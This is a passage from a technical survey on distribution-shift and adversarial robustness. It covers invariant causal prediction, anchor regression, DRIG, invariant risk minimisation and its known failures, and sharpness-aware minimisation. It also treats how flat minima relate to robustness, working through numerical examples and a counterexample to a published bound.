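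The converse is harder because sets of variables other than the set of causes can also pass an invariance test. Suppose that the environments differ only in s. The best prediction of Y from X2 alone is 2/(2 + s) times X2, which is 0.89·X2 at s = 0.25 and 0.33·X2 at s = 4, so X2 fails. X1 and X2 together fail for a similar reason. X1 alone passes, but so does the empty set, because Y has the same distribution in every environment.

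Invariant causal prediction (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2016) deals with this ambiguity by testing every subset of the variables for invariance across the observed environments and returning only the variables that belong to every subset that passes. In the example, it returns no variables, because the empty set and {X1} both pass and have none in common. If a further environment changes the variance of X1, the variance of Y changes too, so the empty set fails and the method returns X1.

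With probability at least 1 − α, where α is the error rate of the tests, every variable the method returns is a direct cause. This is because the set of true causes passes its test with at least that probability, and whenever it does, the variables common to all passing subsets must all be true causes. The guarantee holds however few or weak the environments are, but the method may return no variables if the environments are weak. Bühlmann describes an application to 6,170 yeast genes, with 160 samples of normal yeast as one environment and 1,479 samples with one deleted gene each as the other. The method found only eight significant effects, and the deletion experiments confirmed six of them as strong.

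### The minimax theorem

Invariance also guarantees low worst-case risk, as Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, proved. Let S be a set of variables for which the distribution of Y given X_S is the same in every training environment. The uncertainty set contains all distributions with that same relation between X_S and Y, apart from a technical condition on their densities. The theorem states that

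f_S(x) = E[Y | X_S = x_S]

has the lowest worst-case squared error over this set among all continuous functions. If S contains exactly the direct causes, f_S is the causal predictor.

The proof constructs a bad case for every rival predictor f:

1. Take any distribution Q in the set.
2. Keep the joint distribution of X_S and Y, but draw the remaining variables independently of both. The new distribution P is also in the set, because the relation between X_S and Y has not changed.
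3. Under P, the remaining variables contain no information about Y, so f cannot have a lower risk than f_S, the best function of X_S alone.
4. The risk of f on P is therefore at least the risk of f_S on Q. Since this works for every Q, the worst case of f is at least as bad as the worst case of f_S.

Cutting the link between Y and X2 is enough to create a bad case, even without extreme values. At s = 0.25, the best predictor in the example is 0.2·X1 + 0.8·X2, and X2 has variance 2.25. Replacing X2 with an independent variable of the same variance raises this predictor's risk to 1 + 0.8² × (1 + 2.25) = 3.08, while the causal predictor's risk stays at 1.

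The theorem assumes that the relation between X_S and Y will also hold in future environments, which no training data can confirm. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues believe that no useful guarantee about unseen environments is possible without such an assumption. The choice of S also matters. If only s varies, the empty set is invariant and the theorem applies to it too, but the resulting predictor always predicts 0 and has a risk of 2. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) estimates the worst-case risk of each stable subset and selects the subset with the lowest.

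If interventions can set all the covariates (the variables used for prediction) to any values, only the causal predictor minimizes worst-case risk. *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* proves this by considering another predictor that differs from the causal one at some point a. When the covariates are set to a, the other predictor's risk is the variance of the noise in Y plus the squared difference between the two predictions. The causal predictor's risk is always the noise variance alone. In the example, the predictor 0.2·X1 + 0.8·X2 predicts 9 when X1 is set to 1 and X2 to 11. Y averages 1 and the noise variance is 1, so the predictor's risk is 1 + 8² = 65.

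In image data, the causal variables are hidden and only the pixels are observed. The same work proves that the worst-case problem still has a unique best predictor from pixels to label, but that this predictor does not identify the hidden variables, because any invertible recoding of them can give the same predictions. A model can therefore predict robustly without representing the true causes.

Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, allow hidden variables that influence both the covariates and Y. Write ξ for the part of Y that the covariates do not cause. The risk of a predictor g under an intervention is then

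E[(f(X) − g(X))²] + E[ξ²] + 2E[ξ(f(X) − g(X))]

where f is the causal function. A rival can beat f only if the last term is negative, which requires the covariates to contain information about ξ. An intervention that makes the covariates independent of the hidden variables sets this term to zero. One such intervention in the uncertainty set is enough to make f minimax, meaning that no other predictor has a lower worst-case risk. For linear predictors, interventions that create unlimited variation in every direction of the covariates have the same effect.

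Even when f is known to be optimal, it still has to be identified from the training data. If the interventions move the covariates outside their training range, different causal functions can fit that data equally well, so Christiansen and colleagues need assumptions about how f extends beyond that range.

### Bounded shifts

Now suppose that interventions can change s but cannot cut the link between Y and X2. A predictor that gives weight w to X2 and 1 − w to X1 has the error (1 − w)·N2 − w·N3, so its risk is

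(1 − w)² + w²s

Weights that do not sum to one only increase the error. At s = 0.25, the best w is 0.8, which gives a risk of 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2. At s = 4, the same predictor has a risk of 0.04 + 2.56 = 2.6. The causal predictor, with w = 0, has a risk of 1 at every s, and the two predictors have equal risk at s = 1.5.

If s can be at most B, the worst case is s = B. The best weight is then w = 1/(1 + B), and the worst-case risk is B/(1 + B). Even a nonlinear predictor could not improve on this, because no predictor has a lower risk at s = B. The worst-case risk is below 1 for every finite B (0.8 for B = 4 and 0.99 for B = 99). As B grows, the weight on X2 approaches zero and the risk approaches 1, so the causal predictor is the limit of robust predictors as the shifts grow without bound. For any known limit on s, a predictor that makes some use of X2 has a lower worst-case risk than the causal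 predictor.

That advantage depends on setting the limit correctly. The minimax predictor for B = 4 has higher risk than the causal predictor once s exceeds 9, and its risk is 4.64 at s = 100. Christiansen and colleagues prove more generally that a minimax predictor's worst-case risk is never higher than the causal predictor's if the real interventions belong to the assumed class, but can be higher if they do not.

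A Wasserstein set that covers the same shift gives a much weaker guarantee. With labels fixed, the distributions at s = 0.25 and s = 4 are 1.5 apart in the root-mean-square Wasserstein distance, since the standard deviation of N3 rises from 0.5 to 2. But a set with radius 1.5 around the training distribution also allows an attacker to move X1, which changes its relation to Y. For a linear predictor with weight vector b, the worst-case risk over a set of radius δ is (√risk + δ‖b‖)², which is (1 + 1.5)² = 6.25 for the causal predictor. The best linear predictor nearly ignores both inputs and has a worst-case risk of about 1.97. If causal knowledge restricts the set to changes in s up to 4, the best worst-case risk falls to 0.8, because the set no longer includes shifts that the process would not produce.

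### Anchor regression and DRIG

*Anchor regression* (2018) makes the strength of the protection adjustable. It requires an anchor A, a variable that the rest of the system does not influence, such as the hospital or time period from which the data come. If r is the prediction error Y − Xb, the method chooses the weights b that minimise

E[(r − E[r | A])²] + γ · E[(E[r | A])²]

The second term is the part of the error that the anchor can predict. With γ = 1, the two terms add up to the ordinary risk, so the method is ERM. As γ grows, the method increasingly avoids errors whose average differs between environments.

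Bühlmann gives the theorem behind this objective for linear models. For every b, the objective equals the worst-case risk over shifts in the directions in which the anchor acts, with a mean square of up to γ times that in training. If two equally common environments shift X2 by +1 and −1, and s = 0.25, the objective is (1 − w)² + 0.25w² + γw², the same as in the minimax problem with B = 0.25 + γ. The theorem also holds when the anchor acts directly on Y or on hidden variables, which would invalidate the causal predictor's guarantee. A large γ then need not recover the causes, but it still protects against large shifts of the kinds seen in training.

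Anchor regression uses only shifts in averages. If the environments differ in s alone, the average error is zero in each, and the method gives the same answer as ERM for every positive γ. A more general method, Distributional Robustness via Invariant Gradients (DRIG), also uses changes in variance. *Causality-oriented robustness* defines its objective as

R₀ + γ · Σ_e ω_e (R_e − R₀)

where R_e is the risk in environment e, R₀ is the lowest of these risks, and the weights ω_e add up to one. The theory assumes a reference environment with the smallest noise and interventions. DRIG then minimises the worst-case risk over noise whose second moments exceed those of the reference environment by up to γ times the average excess in training.

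For two equally weighted environments with s = 0.25 and s = 4, the DRIG predictor is the minimax predictor for B = 0.25 + 1.875γ. Group DRO minimises the higher of the two risks, which here gives the same predictor as DRIG with γ = 2.

| Predictor | Weight on X2 | Risk at s = 0.25 | Risk at s = 4 | Risk at s = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM at s = 0.25 only (γ = 0) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 2.60 | 64.04 |
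| ERM on both environments (γ = 1) | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 10.70 |
| Group DRO (γ = 2) | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 4.64 |
| DRIG with γ = 10 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 1.15 |
| Causal predictor (γ → ∞) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ordinary ERM trained on both environments beats the causal predictor in each of them. Increasing γ in DRIG extends protection beyond the largest shift in training but reduces accuracy somewhat on milder shifts. Group DRO has no parameter for extending its protection in this way. As γ → ∞, DRIG recovers the causal predictor only if the environments change the covariates in enough directions and do not intervene on Y or on hidden variables. In a simulation in *Causality-oriented robustness* that also intervened on Y, the causal predictor's error rose with the strength of the interventions, and DRIG did better.

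These guarantees are for linear models. In *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning*, Sola, Bühlmann and Shen (2025) train an autoencoder, a network that compresses the covariates into a few numbers and reconstructs them, and then apply DRIG to those numbers. They prove that the resulting predictor has the lowest worst-case risk among all square-integrable functions if the autoencoder recovers the true underlying variables up to a linear map and a shift, and the noise and interventions have elliptical distributions, such as the normal. In tests on gene-expression data, performance levelled off once γ exceeded about 10.

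### Shifts in directions that training never showed

Increasing γ strengthens protection only against shifts in directions in which the training environments vary. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, study how much robustness any method can achieve when future shifts also occur in new directions. Many causal models then fit the training data, and the same predictor has a different worst-case risk under each. Kostin and colleagues look for the predictor that minimises the highest of these risks.

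A case with one input illustrates the problem. Suppose that X has variance 1 in training, the regression slope of Y on X is 1, and the errors around the regression line have variance 1. No environment has shifted X, so the data cannot separate its causal effect from that of a hidden common cause. All that anyone knows is that the causal slope lies between −2 and 2. If future data shift X independently by an amount with mean square m, a predictor with slope b ≥ 0 can have a risk as high as

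1 + (b − 1)² + m(2 + b)²

The last term is the added risk if the causal slope is −2. For m = 1, ERM uses b = 1 and can have a risk of 10, whereas ignoring X limits the risk to 6, the lowest possible worst-case risk. For m = 0.1, the best slope is 0.73, with a worst-case risk of 1.82, compared with 1.90 for ERM.

Kostin and colleagues prove a similar result for linear models with many inputs. Once the new shifts are large enough, the best predictor gives no weight to their directions, but its worst-case risk still grows in proportion to the shifts' mean square. The risks of ERM and anchor regression generally grow faster, and they grow at the same rate as each other if all the shifts are in new directions.

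The researchers tested this on gene-expression data with 28 target genes, predicting each from the three genes most correlated with it. The training data combined normal cells with cells in which one of the three predictor genes was switched off. When the test data had only the same kind of intervention, anchor regression and DRIG did best. When some of the test data came from interventions on the other two genes, both did worse than ERM, and the new predictor did better than all three. The theory covers only linear models, so these results are evidence that the problem also arises in real data but don't prove the new predictor is optimal there.

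### Invariant risk minimisation

The methods above need covariates that could plausibly be causes, or at least a linear model of how they interact. Arjovsky and colleagues designed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) to learn suitable features from raw inputs such as pixels. A network computes features Φ(x), and a final classifier g turns them into a prediction. IRM solves

min over Φ and g of Σ_e R_e(g∘Φ), such that g minimises R_e(g∘Φ) in every environment e

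The condition is hard to enforce, because checking it requires solving a separate minimisation problem in each environment. The practical version therefore replaces g with a single scale factor c, fixed at 1, and adds a penalty:

min over f of Σ_e [ R_e(f) + λ · (slope of R_e(c·f) in c, at c = 1)² ]

The penalty is zero if scaling all predictions slightly up or down would not lower the risk in any environment. For squared error, the slope of the risk with respect to this scaling is −2E[(Y − f)f], so a zero penalty requires the prediction to be uncorrelated with its own error in every environment.

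If the two environments in the X1, Y, X2 example differ only in s, a large penalty leads to the causal predictor, as intended. Giving X2 any weight makes the correlation between prediction and error depend on s, so X2 must have zero weight. Among the remaining predictors, the causal one has the lowest risk.

It fails if the variance of X1 also differs between environments. Suppose X1 has variance 4 in the environment with s = 0.25 and variance 1 in the environment with s = 4. The predictor 0.87·X1 + 0.16·X2 then has zero penalty in both, up to rounding. Its risks are 0.72 and 0.81, below the causal predictor's 1, so it has a lower IRM objective than the causal predictor however large λ is. But its risk rises to about 3.3 at s = 100. This can happen because the penalty imposes one equation per environment, and two equations in two weights can have a solution with a nonzero weight on X2.

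Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski analysed this weakness in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020). For a linear model, they proved that IRM can select a predictor that relies on spurious features unless there are more environments than spurious features. This can happen because changes in the spurious features across environments can cancel out. Suppose Y has two effects, with noise variances of 0.25 and 4 in one environment and the reverse in the other. Their average has a noise variance of 1.06 in both environments, so it looks invariant. Combining it with X1 gives a risk of 0.52, but if both variances later rise to 100, the risk of that predictor rises to 12. For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that a predictor can nearly satisfy the IRM penalty in training and still behave like an ERM predictor on test data that differ enough from the training data.

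In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), Kamath and colleagues compared IRM's original condition with the practical version, which replaces it with a penalty. They found very simple problems, similar to those that motivated IRM, in which the practical version misses the invariant predictor and can do worse than ERM in new environments. These failures occur even with unlimited data, and small samples make them worse.

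One reply is to give up protection against arbitrarily strong shifts, as anchor regression and DRIG do. Sola and colleagues found that IRM did worse than ERM on their simulated data, and they suggest this was because the shifts were limited in strength. This criticism applies even when IRM finds the causal predictor, since the causal predictor's risk of 1 in the example is higher than ERM's risk in both training environments.

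Other researchers give the learner more information in the form of pairs, such as photographs of the same bird against two backgrounds. Earlier methods penalised any difference between the predictions for the two members of a pair. Bai, Currie and colleagues (2025), in *GRIT*, remove the unwanted directions before training the final predictor:

1. Use a pretrained network to turn each picture into a list of features, and subtract the features of one member of each pair from those of the other.
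2. Find the few directions in which these differences vary most.
3. Remove those directions from the features of all the training pictures, then train a predictor on what is left.

In the X1, Y, X2 example, a pair with the same X1 and Y but different values of X2 differs only in the X2 direction. Removing that direction leaves X1, so ERM finds the causal predictor from a single environment. Real pairs also differ by accident. A penalty on prediction differences discourages the use of every direction in which the pairs differ, including the accidental ones, while GRIT removes only the strongest. GRIT's proven risk bound assumes that the label, given the remaining features, has the same distribution in every environment. The part of the bound due to errors in finding the directions grows with the accidental differences. It shrinks roughly as 1/√k for k pairs, once k is large compared with the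 number of features.

Using pairs requires knowing in advance which changes should not affect the label, whereas IRM is meant to learn this from the environments. The pairs must also cover all the relevant changes. In the UrbanCars dataset, both the background and a second object in the picture are spurious features. Combining pairs that vary the background with pairs that vary the object gave higher worst-group accuracy than either kind of pair alone.

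## Proofs about flat minima and changes to the input

Sharpness is about changes to a model's weights, while the other three properties are about changes to the data. A proof that flatness protects against altered inputs must therefore convert a change in the input into a change in the weights. This conversion is exact for a linear model and a single input, but for networks it needs strong assumptions, and one published guarantee of this kind is false.

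### Sharpness-aware minimisation

SAM chooses the weights w by solving

min over w of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε) ]

usually with a small penalty on the size of the weights. The problem has the same form as adversarial training, except that the adversary changes the weights instead of the pictures. Foret and colleagues motivate it with a bound that holds with high probability over the choice of training set:

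risk of w ≤ [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε) ] + h(‖w‖²/ρ²)

where h is an increasing function. The risk here is on the distribution that produced the training set, so the bound covers neither shifts nor attacks, and only experiments can tell whether SAM helps against them.

Finding the worst ε exactly would be too slow. SAM approximates it, and each update has two steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at w and move a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest: ε̂ = ρ∇L(w)/‖∇L(w)‖.
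2. Compute the gradient again at w + ε̂, then apply it to the original weights: w ← w − η∇L(w + ε̂), where η is the step size.

SAM's first step is the counterpart of a fast gradient attack on an image. SAM computes two gradients per update, so it takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training. In one comparison by Foret and colleagues, it lowered a wide residual network's test error on CIFAR-10 from 2.2% to 1.6%.

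### From inputs to weights in a linear model

A linear model computes the score w·x. Changing the input by δ changes the score by w·δ, and changing the weights by Δ changes it by Δ·x, so either kind of change can have the same effect on the score as the other. Walter and colleagues start from this observation. If the loss hardly changes when the weights change slightly, it should also hardly change when the input changes slightly.

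The size of the input change that matches a given weight change depends on the lengths of w and x. A weight change of length ρ alters the score by at most ρ‖x‖, and an input change of length δ alters it by at most δ‖w‖. If ‖x‖ = 10 and ‖w‖ = 5, weight changes of length up to 0.1 have the same range of effects on the score as input changes of length up to 0.2.

The argument is weaker for a whole dataset, because an attacker can change each picture differently, whereas sharpness is measured with one weight change shared by all of them. Suppose there are 100 training pictures of length 10, at right angles to one another. An attack of size 0.2 can lower the score for the correct label by 1 on every picture. A weight change of size 0.1 can do the same to any one picture, but if it lowers all 100 scores equally, it can lower each by only 0.1. The average loss can therefore look flat even though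 every picture is easy to attack.

### Yoo and Yoon's extension to networks

Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, extend the conversion to networks through the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of a network's outputs. Let J_x contain the slopes with respect to the pixels and J_w those with respect to the weights. For small changes,

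f(x + δ; w) ≈ f(x; w) + J_x δ
f(x; w + Δ) ≈ f(x; w) + J_w Δ

so the two changes have the same effect if J_x δ = J_w Δ. The singular values of a matrix measure how much it stretches vectors in different directions. Yoo and Yoon use the largest and smallest, σ_max and σ_min, to prove two conversion rates:

- Some input change of length at most γ · σ_max(J_w)/σ_min(J_x) matches any weight change of length up to γ.
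- Some weight change of length at most γ · σ_max(J_x)/σ_min(J_w) matches any input change of length up to γ.

The ratio for a dataset is the highest ratio among its pictures. In a linear model with one output, J_x is w and J_w is x, so the rates reduce to ‖x‖/‖w‖ and ‖w‖/‖x‖, as above.

On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Yoo and Yoon measured singular values from 0.20 to 13.48 for the inputs and from 4.55 to 52.56 for the weights. Matching a weight change of length 1 may then take an input change of length up to 263, and matching an input change of length 1 may take a weight change of length up to 3.0. If these rates also held for a network trained with SAM, zero loss throughout SAM's usual radius of 0.05 would guarantee zero loss only for input changes of length up to 0.017. The Euclidean attacks in Yoo and Yoon's CIFAR experiments could change the input by up to 0.5.

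The conversion also works from robust inputs to flat weights. Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the pictures. Suppose the copies fill a ball of radius γ around each picture and the model has zero loss on all of them. With the CIFAR-100 rates, any weight change of up to γ/263 has the same effect as an input change inside the ball, so the loss stays at zero. Yoo and Yoon's formal theorem states that the sharpest zero-loss model for the augmented data is at least as flat as the sharpest for the original data. If both are judged on the original pictures, this is almost automatic, because every model with zero loss on the balls also has zero loss at their centres. The theorem does not show that augmentation makes the models found by training flatter.

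Their third theorem brings flatness into a bound for shifted data:

risk on new data ≤ loss on augmented training data + total variation distance + complexity term

A wider flat region makes the complexity term smaller but does not change the total variation distance, the share of probability mass that moves in the shift. In Waterbirds, a shift from 95% matching backgrounds to 50% has a distance of 0.45, so the bound allows the error rate to rise by 45 percentage points for both flat and sharp models. The complexity term can also be larger than 1, the highest possible error rate. With a million weights, 50,000 pictures and a flat radius half as wide as the whole region of possible weights, it is at least 3.7.

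The proofs rest on three strong assumptions:

- The network behaves linearly over the whole range of changes. Yoo and Yoon support this with results on very wide networks, whose weights barely move in training.
- Both Jacobians have full rank, so that some change to the weights or the input can produce any small change in the outputs.
- The model has zero loss on every altered copy. The last step of the proof replaces the highest loss in each ball with the average loss over the copies, which is valid if both are zero but not in general. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is never exactly zero for finite weights.

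Yoo and Yoon also tested the theory by training networks with five augmentation methods. AugMix and PixMix blend images, RandAugment chooses edits by a policy, and DeepAug and StyleAug alter images with a second network. The table gives results on CIFAR-100, with corruptions that include noise, blur and fog. Lower is better in the last three columns.

| Training | Copies within distance 0.5 of the original | Sharpness | Error on corrupted pictures | Error under Euclidean attack |
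|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | – | 9.0 | 59.1% | 98.7% |
| AugMix | 9.9% | 8.4 | 42.6% | 92.8% |
| RandAugment | 3.8% | 8.0 | 46.6% | 95.9% |
| PixMix | 0.1% | 8.0 | 35.1% | 90.1% |
| DeepAug | 0.01% | 13.5 | 62.3% | 98.4% |
| StyleAug | 0% | 42.8 | 70.9% | 99.7% |
| Adversarial training | – | 20.8 | 52.5% | 89.3% |

The three methods that produce a fair number of copies near the originals led to flatter and more robust networks than ERM, as the theory predicts. But PixMix produced only about 1/80 as many nearby copies as AugMix and still did better in both robustness tests. The ranking by flatness also depends on the measure. Yoo and Yoon used two other measures, and by one of them DeepAug gave the flattest network of the five. On PACS, which tests whether a classifier copes with a new style such as sketches or cartoons, StyleAug reached the highest accuracy (83.7%, against 79.8% for ERM),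 although it produces no nearby copies.

Adversarial training is the clearest exception, and it shows that a network can become harder to fool without becoming flatter. It gave the lowest error under attack in the table, but the network was sharper than the ERM network on all three measures. Yoo and Yoon conjecture that adversarial training finds minima that are flat only within a small region. The result does not contradict their theorem, because the network still fails on 89% of attacked pictures, so its loss around them is far from zero.

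### DRO over distributions of models

A second link between flatness and robustness needs no conversion from weights to inputs. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Transport Model Distributional Robustness*, apply DRO to a distribution Q over models instead of a distribution over data:

min over Q of [ max over Q′ within Wasserstein distance ρ of Q of E[L(w)], with w drawn from Q′ ]

Q can be a single model, an ensemble, or a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are random. Nguyen and colleagues prove that SAM is the single-model case if the distance between two models is defined as Euclidean up to ρ and infinite beyond it. Q′ can then contain only models within ρ of the original, and its average loss is highest when all its probability is on the model with the highest loss. Adversarial training is a case of DRO for the same reason, with images in place of models.

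The infinite cost beyond ρ is necessary. Suppose the loss is w² and the model is at the minimum, w = 0. If the budget limited only the mean distance, to ρ, an adversary could move a share s of the probability a distance ρ/s. The average loss would be s · (ρ/s)² = ρ²/s, which grows without limit as s approaches 0.

SAM and adversarial training are thus both forms of DRO, but they protect against different changes. SAM's uncertainty set contains models, and the training data stay fixed. Low loss for all nearby models does not imply low loss on other data without a conversion like Yoo and Yoon's. Nguyen and colleagues tested their broader method on ordinary CIFAR test images, where a wide residual network reached 84.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 82.7% with SAM.

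In diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise in many steps, a change of weights does correspond to a distribution shift. For a simplified model where only the last layer learns, *Understanding Flatness in Generative Models* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2025) shows that a small weight change affects the loss in the same way as multiplying the data density by e^(−I(x)), where I is a quadratic function that depends on the weight change. A flat minimum therefore has the same loss on a family of reweighted distributions. The family contains only shifts that correspond to small weight changes, so it need not include the ones that occur in practice.

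### Relative sharpness and adversarial examples

Walter and colleagues studied whether flatness protects a classifier against attacks. They measure sharpness using the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, measures total curvature. A layer's relative sharpness is the trace for that layer multiplied by the squared size of its weights.

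For the last layer, they derive a simple formula. Let h be the features that enter this layer, W its weights, and p_j the probability the network gives to class j. For one picture and cross-entropy loss,

κ = ‖W‖² · ‖h‖² · Σ_j p_j(1 − p_j)

The last factor measures the network's uncertainty. With two classes, it is 0.5 when the network gives each a probability of 50%, 0.18 when it gives one of them 90%, and 0.002 at 99.9%. The formula does not use the true label, so a confident mistake looks as flat as an equally confident correct answer.

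They then derive a limit on how much an attack can raise the loss:

1. Assume that the features change by at most L times as much as the picture. An attack of size δ then changes them by at most Lδ.
2. Because the last layer is linear, treat this as a change to its weights. Relative to the size of the weights, the change is at most Lδ/r, where r is the smallest length the features can have.
3. Expand the loss into a slope term, a curvature term and a remainder.
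4. Drop the slope term, because the slope is zero at a minimum.

The result is

rise in loss ≤ (L²δ²/2r²) · κ + (δ³/24r³) · K · m · L⁶

for K classes and m features. A flatter model can withstand a larger δ before its loss rises by a given amount. Even at κ = 0 the remainder limits δ, so the guarantee is only local. Walter and colleagues do not present it as tight enough for practical use.

In their experiments, they changed the flatness of trained networks by multiplying the last layer's weights by a factor s. Suppose a two-class network's scores differ by 2, which gives the leading class a probability of 88%. With s = 5, the scores differ by 10 and the probability is 99.995%. The squared weights grow 25-fold, but the uncertainty factor shrinks much more, so κ falls by a factor of about 92. The network still predicts the same label for every picture, and every minimal adversarial perturbation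 stays the same. On CIFAR-10, when the last layer was scaled up, the loss stayed nearly constant for longer along the path of an attack before suddenly rising.

Walter and colleagues also tracked sharpness while an attack changed a picture in ten steps, by up to 8/255 per pixel. Sharpness rose to a peak, where the network was uncertain between labels, then fell almost to zero while the loss kept rising. By then the picture was in a region where the network was confidently wrong, which they call the "Uncanny Valley". The formula for κ explains this pattern, because κ is high where the network is uncertain and low where it is confident, whatever the true label.

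Another experiment shows that flatness can make a network look more robust than it is. An ordinary network had 0% accuracy under attack. After its last layer was multiplied by 100, its accuracy under attack was 93%, the same as without any attack, because the loss had become so flat that the attack could no longer find a direction to move in. But the adversarial examples that had fooled the original network still fooled the scaled one every time. Walter and colleagues conclude that flatness implies local but not global adversarial robustness.

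### The missing first-order term

*When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) shows that the guarantee fails even locally. Training minimises the average loss, so the average slope is zero at a minimum, but the slopes for individual pictures can still be large if they cancel out. For cross-entropy and nonzero features, these individual slopes are never exactly zero at finite weights. Walter and colleagues include the slope term in an earlier inequality but drop it from the final bound.

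Opazo's counterexample has one input number, x, and two classes. The training set contains three examples, all with x = 1, two in class 1 and one in class 0. The best possible model has last-layer weights of 0 for class 0 and log 2 for class 1, which give class 1 a probability of 2/3 at x = 1. The loss on a class-1 example is then log(1 + 2^(−x)).

Changing x from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss by 0.00232, more than 210 times the bound's limit of 0.000011. The slope for this example is −0.231, and a change of 0.01 at that slope gives a rise of 0.00231, almost the whole increase. The model is at a minimum because the slopes of the two class-1 examples exactly cancel that of the class-0 example in the average. For a tolerated rise of 0.0001, the published bound certifies changes of up to 0.03, yet a change of 0.01 raises the loss by 23 times the tolerance.

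The problem does not depend on this example. Halving a small change halves the slope term but divides the curvature term by four, so for small enough changes the slope term is always larger. Opazo checked this on five networks trained on CIFAR-10, with 2,048 test pictures each. When the features changed by 0.1% of their length in the worst direction, the missing slope term was typically 10.6 times the curvature term. The true rise exceeded the curvature term for every picture and network at changes of up to 0.3%.

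The repaired bound keeps the slope:

rise in loss ≤ ‖d‖ · ‖g‖ + (D²/8) · ‖d‖²

Here d is the change in the features, g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features, and D is the largest distance between the last-layer weights of any two classes. In the counterexample, ‖g‖ is 0.231 and D is log 2, so the bound is 0.0023165, just above the true rise in the loss of 0.0023158. For a tolerance of 0.0001, the bound certifies feature changes of up to 0.00043, about 1/69 of the published radius. Dividing this feature radius by L gives the radius for input images, but that still requires a reliable value for L.

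Relative sharpness does not appear in the repaired bound. For small changes, the bound depends mainly on the gradient g, which depends on the true label and can be large where the network is confidently wrong. Flatness in the sense of low curvature therefore cannot certify robustness by itself, even within a small neighbourhood.

Several of Walter and colleagues' findings do not depend on the faulty step. Their formula for relative sharpness is still correct, and Opazo uses it too. They observed rather than derived that attacked pictures move into flat, confidently wrong regions and that adversarial examples transfer to the scaled networks. Their finding that scaling reduces the rise in loss also stands, but it is weaker evidence about curvature than it seemed. Scaling up the last layer makes correct predictions more confident, which shrinks both the slope and the curvature, so the experiment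 does not show which of the two kept the loss low. In the two-class example above, going from s = 1 to s = 5 reduces the slope by a factor of about 500 if the leading class is correct.

### The rescaling objection

Dinh and colleagues' objection in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* applies to any argument from sharpness alone. A network with two weights is enough to show it. The first layer multiplies the input by a, the second multiplies the result by b, and the output is abx. If the only training example has input 1 and target 1, the squared error is

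L(a, b) = (ab − 1)²

The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give zero loss, and both define the function f(x) = x. The second derivatives are 2b² with respect to a and 2a² with respect to b, so the trace of the Hessian is

2(a² + b²)

The trace is 4 for the weights (1, 1) and 2(100 + 0.01) = 200.02 for (10, 0.1). The weights (t, 1/t) define the same function for any t > 0, and their trace grows without limit as t increases.

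SAM's measure gives a similar result. Within a radius of 0.1, the highest loss near (1, 1) is about 0.021, which occurs when both weights rise by 0.071. Near (10, 0.1) it is about 1.00, because raising b from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the output. The first set of weights therefore scores better on SAM's measure, although both networks give the same output for every input.

Distributional robustness, adversarial robustness and causal invariance depend only on the function a network computes. High sharpness therefore does not prove that a model is fragile, since any robust network whose weights can be rescaled without changing that function has equivalent versions that are arbitrarily sharp.

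Yoo and Yoon's conversion rates partly answer the objection. At x = 1, J_x is 1 for both networks, while J_w has length √(a² + b²), which is 1.41 for (1, 1) and 10.0 for (10, 0.1). Under the linear approximation, matching an input change of 0.1 takes a weight change of 0.071 in the first network and 0.01 in the second. The sharper network has a narrower flat region, but a narrower region is enough to give it the same protection. We can therefore infer protection against input changes from a flat radius only if we also know the conversion rate.

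### Measures that survive rescaling

Walter and colleagues mention two proposed measures that do not change under rescaling, adaptive sharpness and relative flatness. Adaptive sharpness measures each weight's change relative to the weight's size. If a changes by a fraction u and b by a fraction v, the output is multiplied by (1 + u)(1 + v), whatever the values of a and b. With u² + v² ≤ 0.01, the highest loss is about 0.021 for both networks.

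Relative flatness instead multiplies the curvature of a layer by the squared size of its weights. For the first layer this gives a² · 2b² = 2(ab)², which is 2 for both networks, and the second layer gives the same value.

But networks with several classes have another redundancy. A softmax, the usual last step of a classifier, turns scores into probabilities that depend only on the differences between the scores. So adding the same vector to the last-layer weights of every class changes all scores equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Opazo points out that κ does change, because its formula contains ‖W‖². In the counterexample, adding 10 to both weights turns (0, 0.693) into (10, 10.693). The probabilities stay at 1/3 and 2/3, but κ rises from 0.21 to 95.

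This defect is in the simplified formula, which is an upper bound on the full relative flatness. The full measure combines curvature and weights so that the common vector has no effect. Opazo repairs the simplified formula by subtracting the average of the classes' weight vectors before computing κ. This gives the lowest κ among all such equivalent versions, but the bound can still be loose. In networks trained on modular addition, it was more than 100 times the full measure.

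The average vector is often small in networks whose weights have not been adjusted after training. Across five networks trained on CIFAR-10, the original κ started 10% to 12% above the repaired value, and the gap narrowed during training. But another standard convention, which sets the weights of one class to zero, doubles κ on average.

The redundancy matters more when κ is part of the training objective. Opazo took 45 trained networks and made an equivalent copy of each with a κ 100 times as high. After one training step with κ in the objective, each copy gave different probabilities from its original. For the five CIFAR-10 networks trained from start to finish, the largest differences in probability were between 0.99 and 1. With the repaired κ, each copy still matched its original to within numerical error.

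A measure free of both redundancies still depends on confidence. In the two-class example with s = 5, the full relative flatness measure also falls by a factor of 92, while every predicted label and every minimal adversarial perturbation stays the same.

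## Solvable models in which the properties conflict

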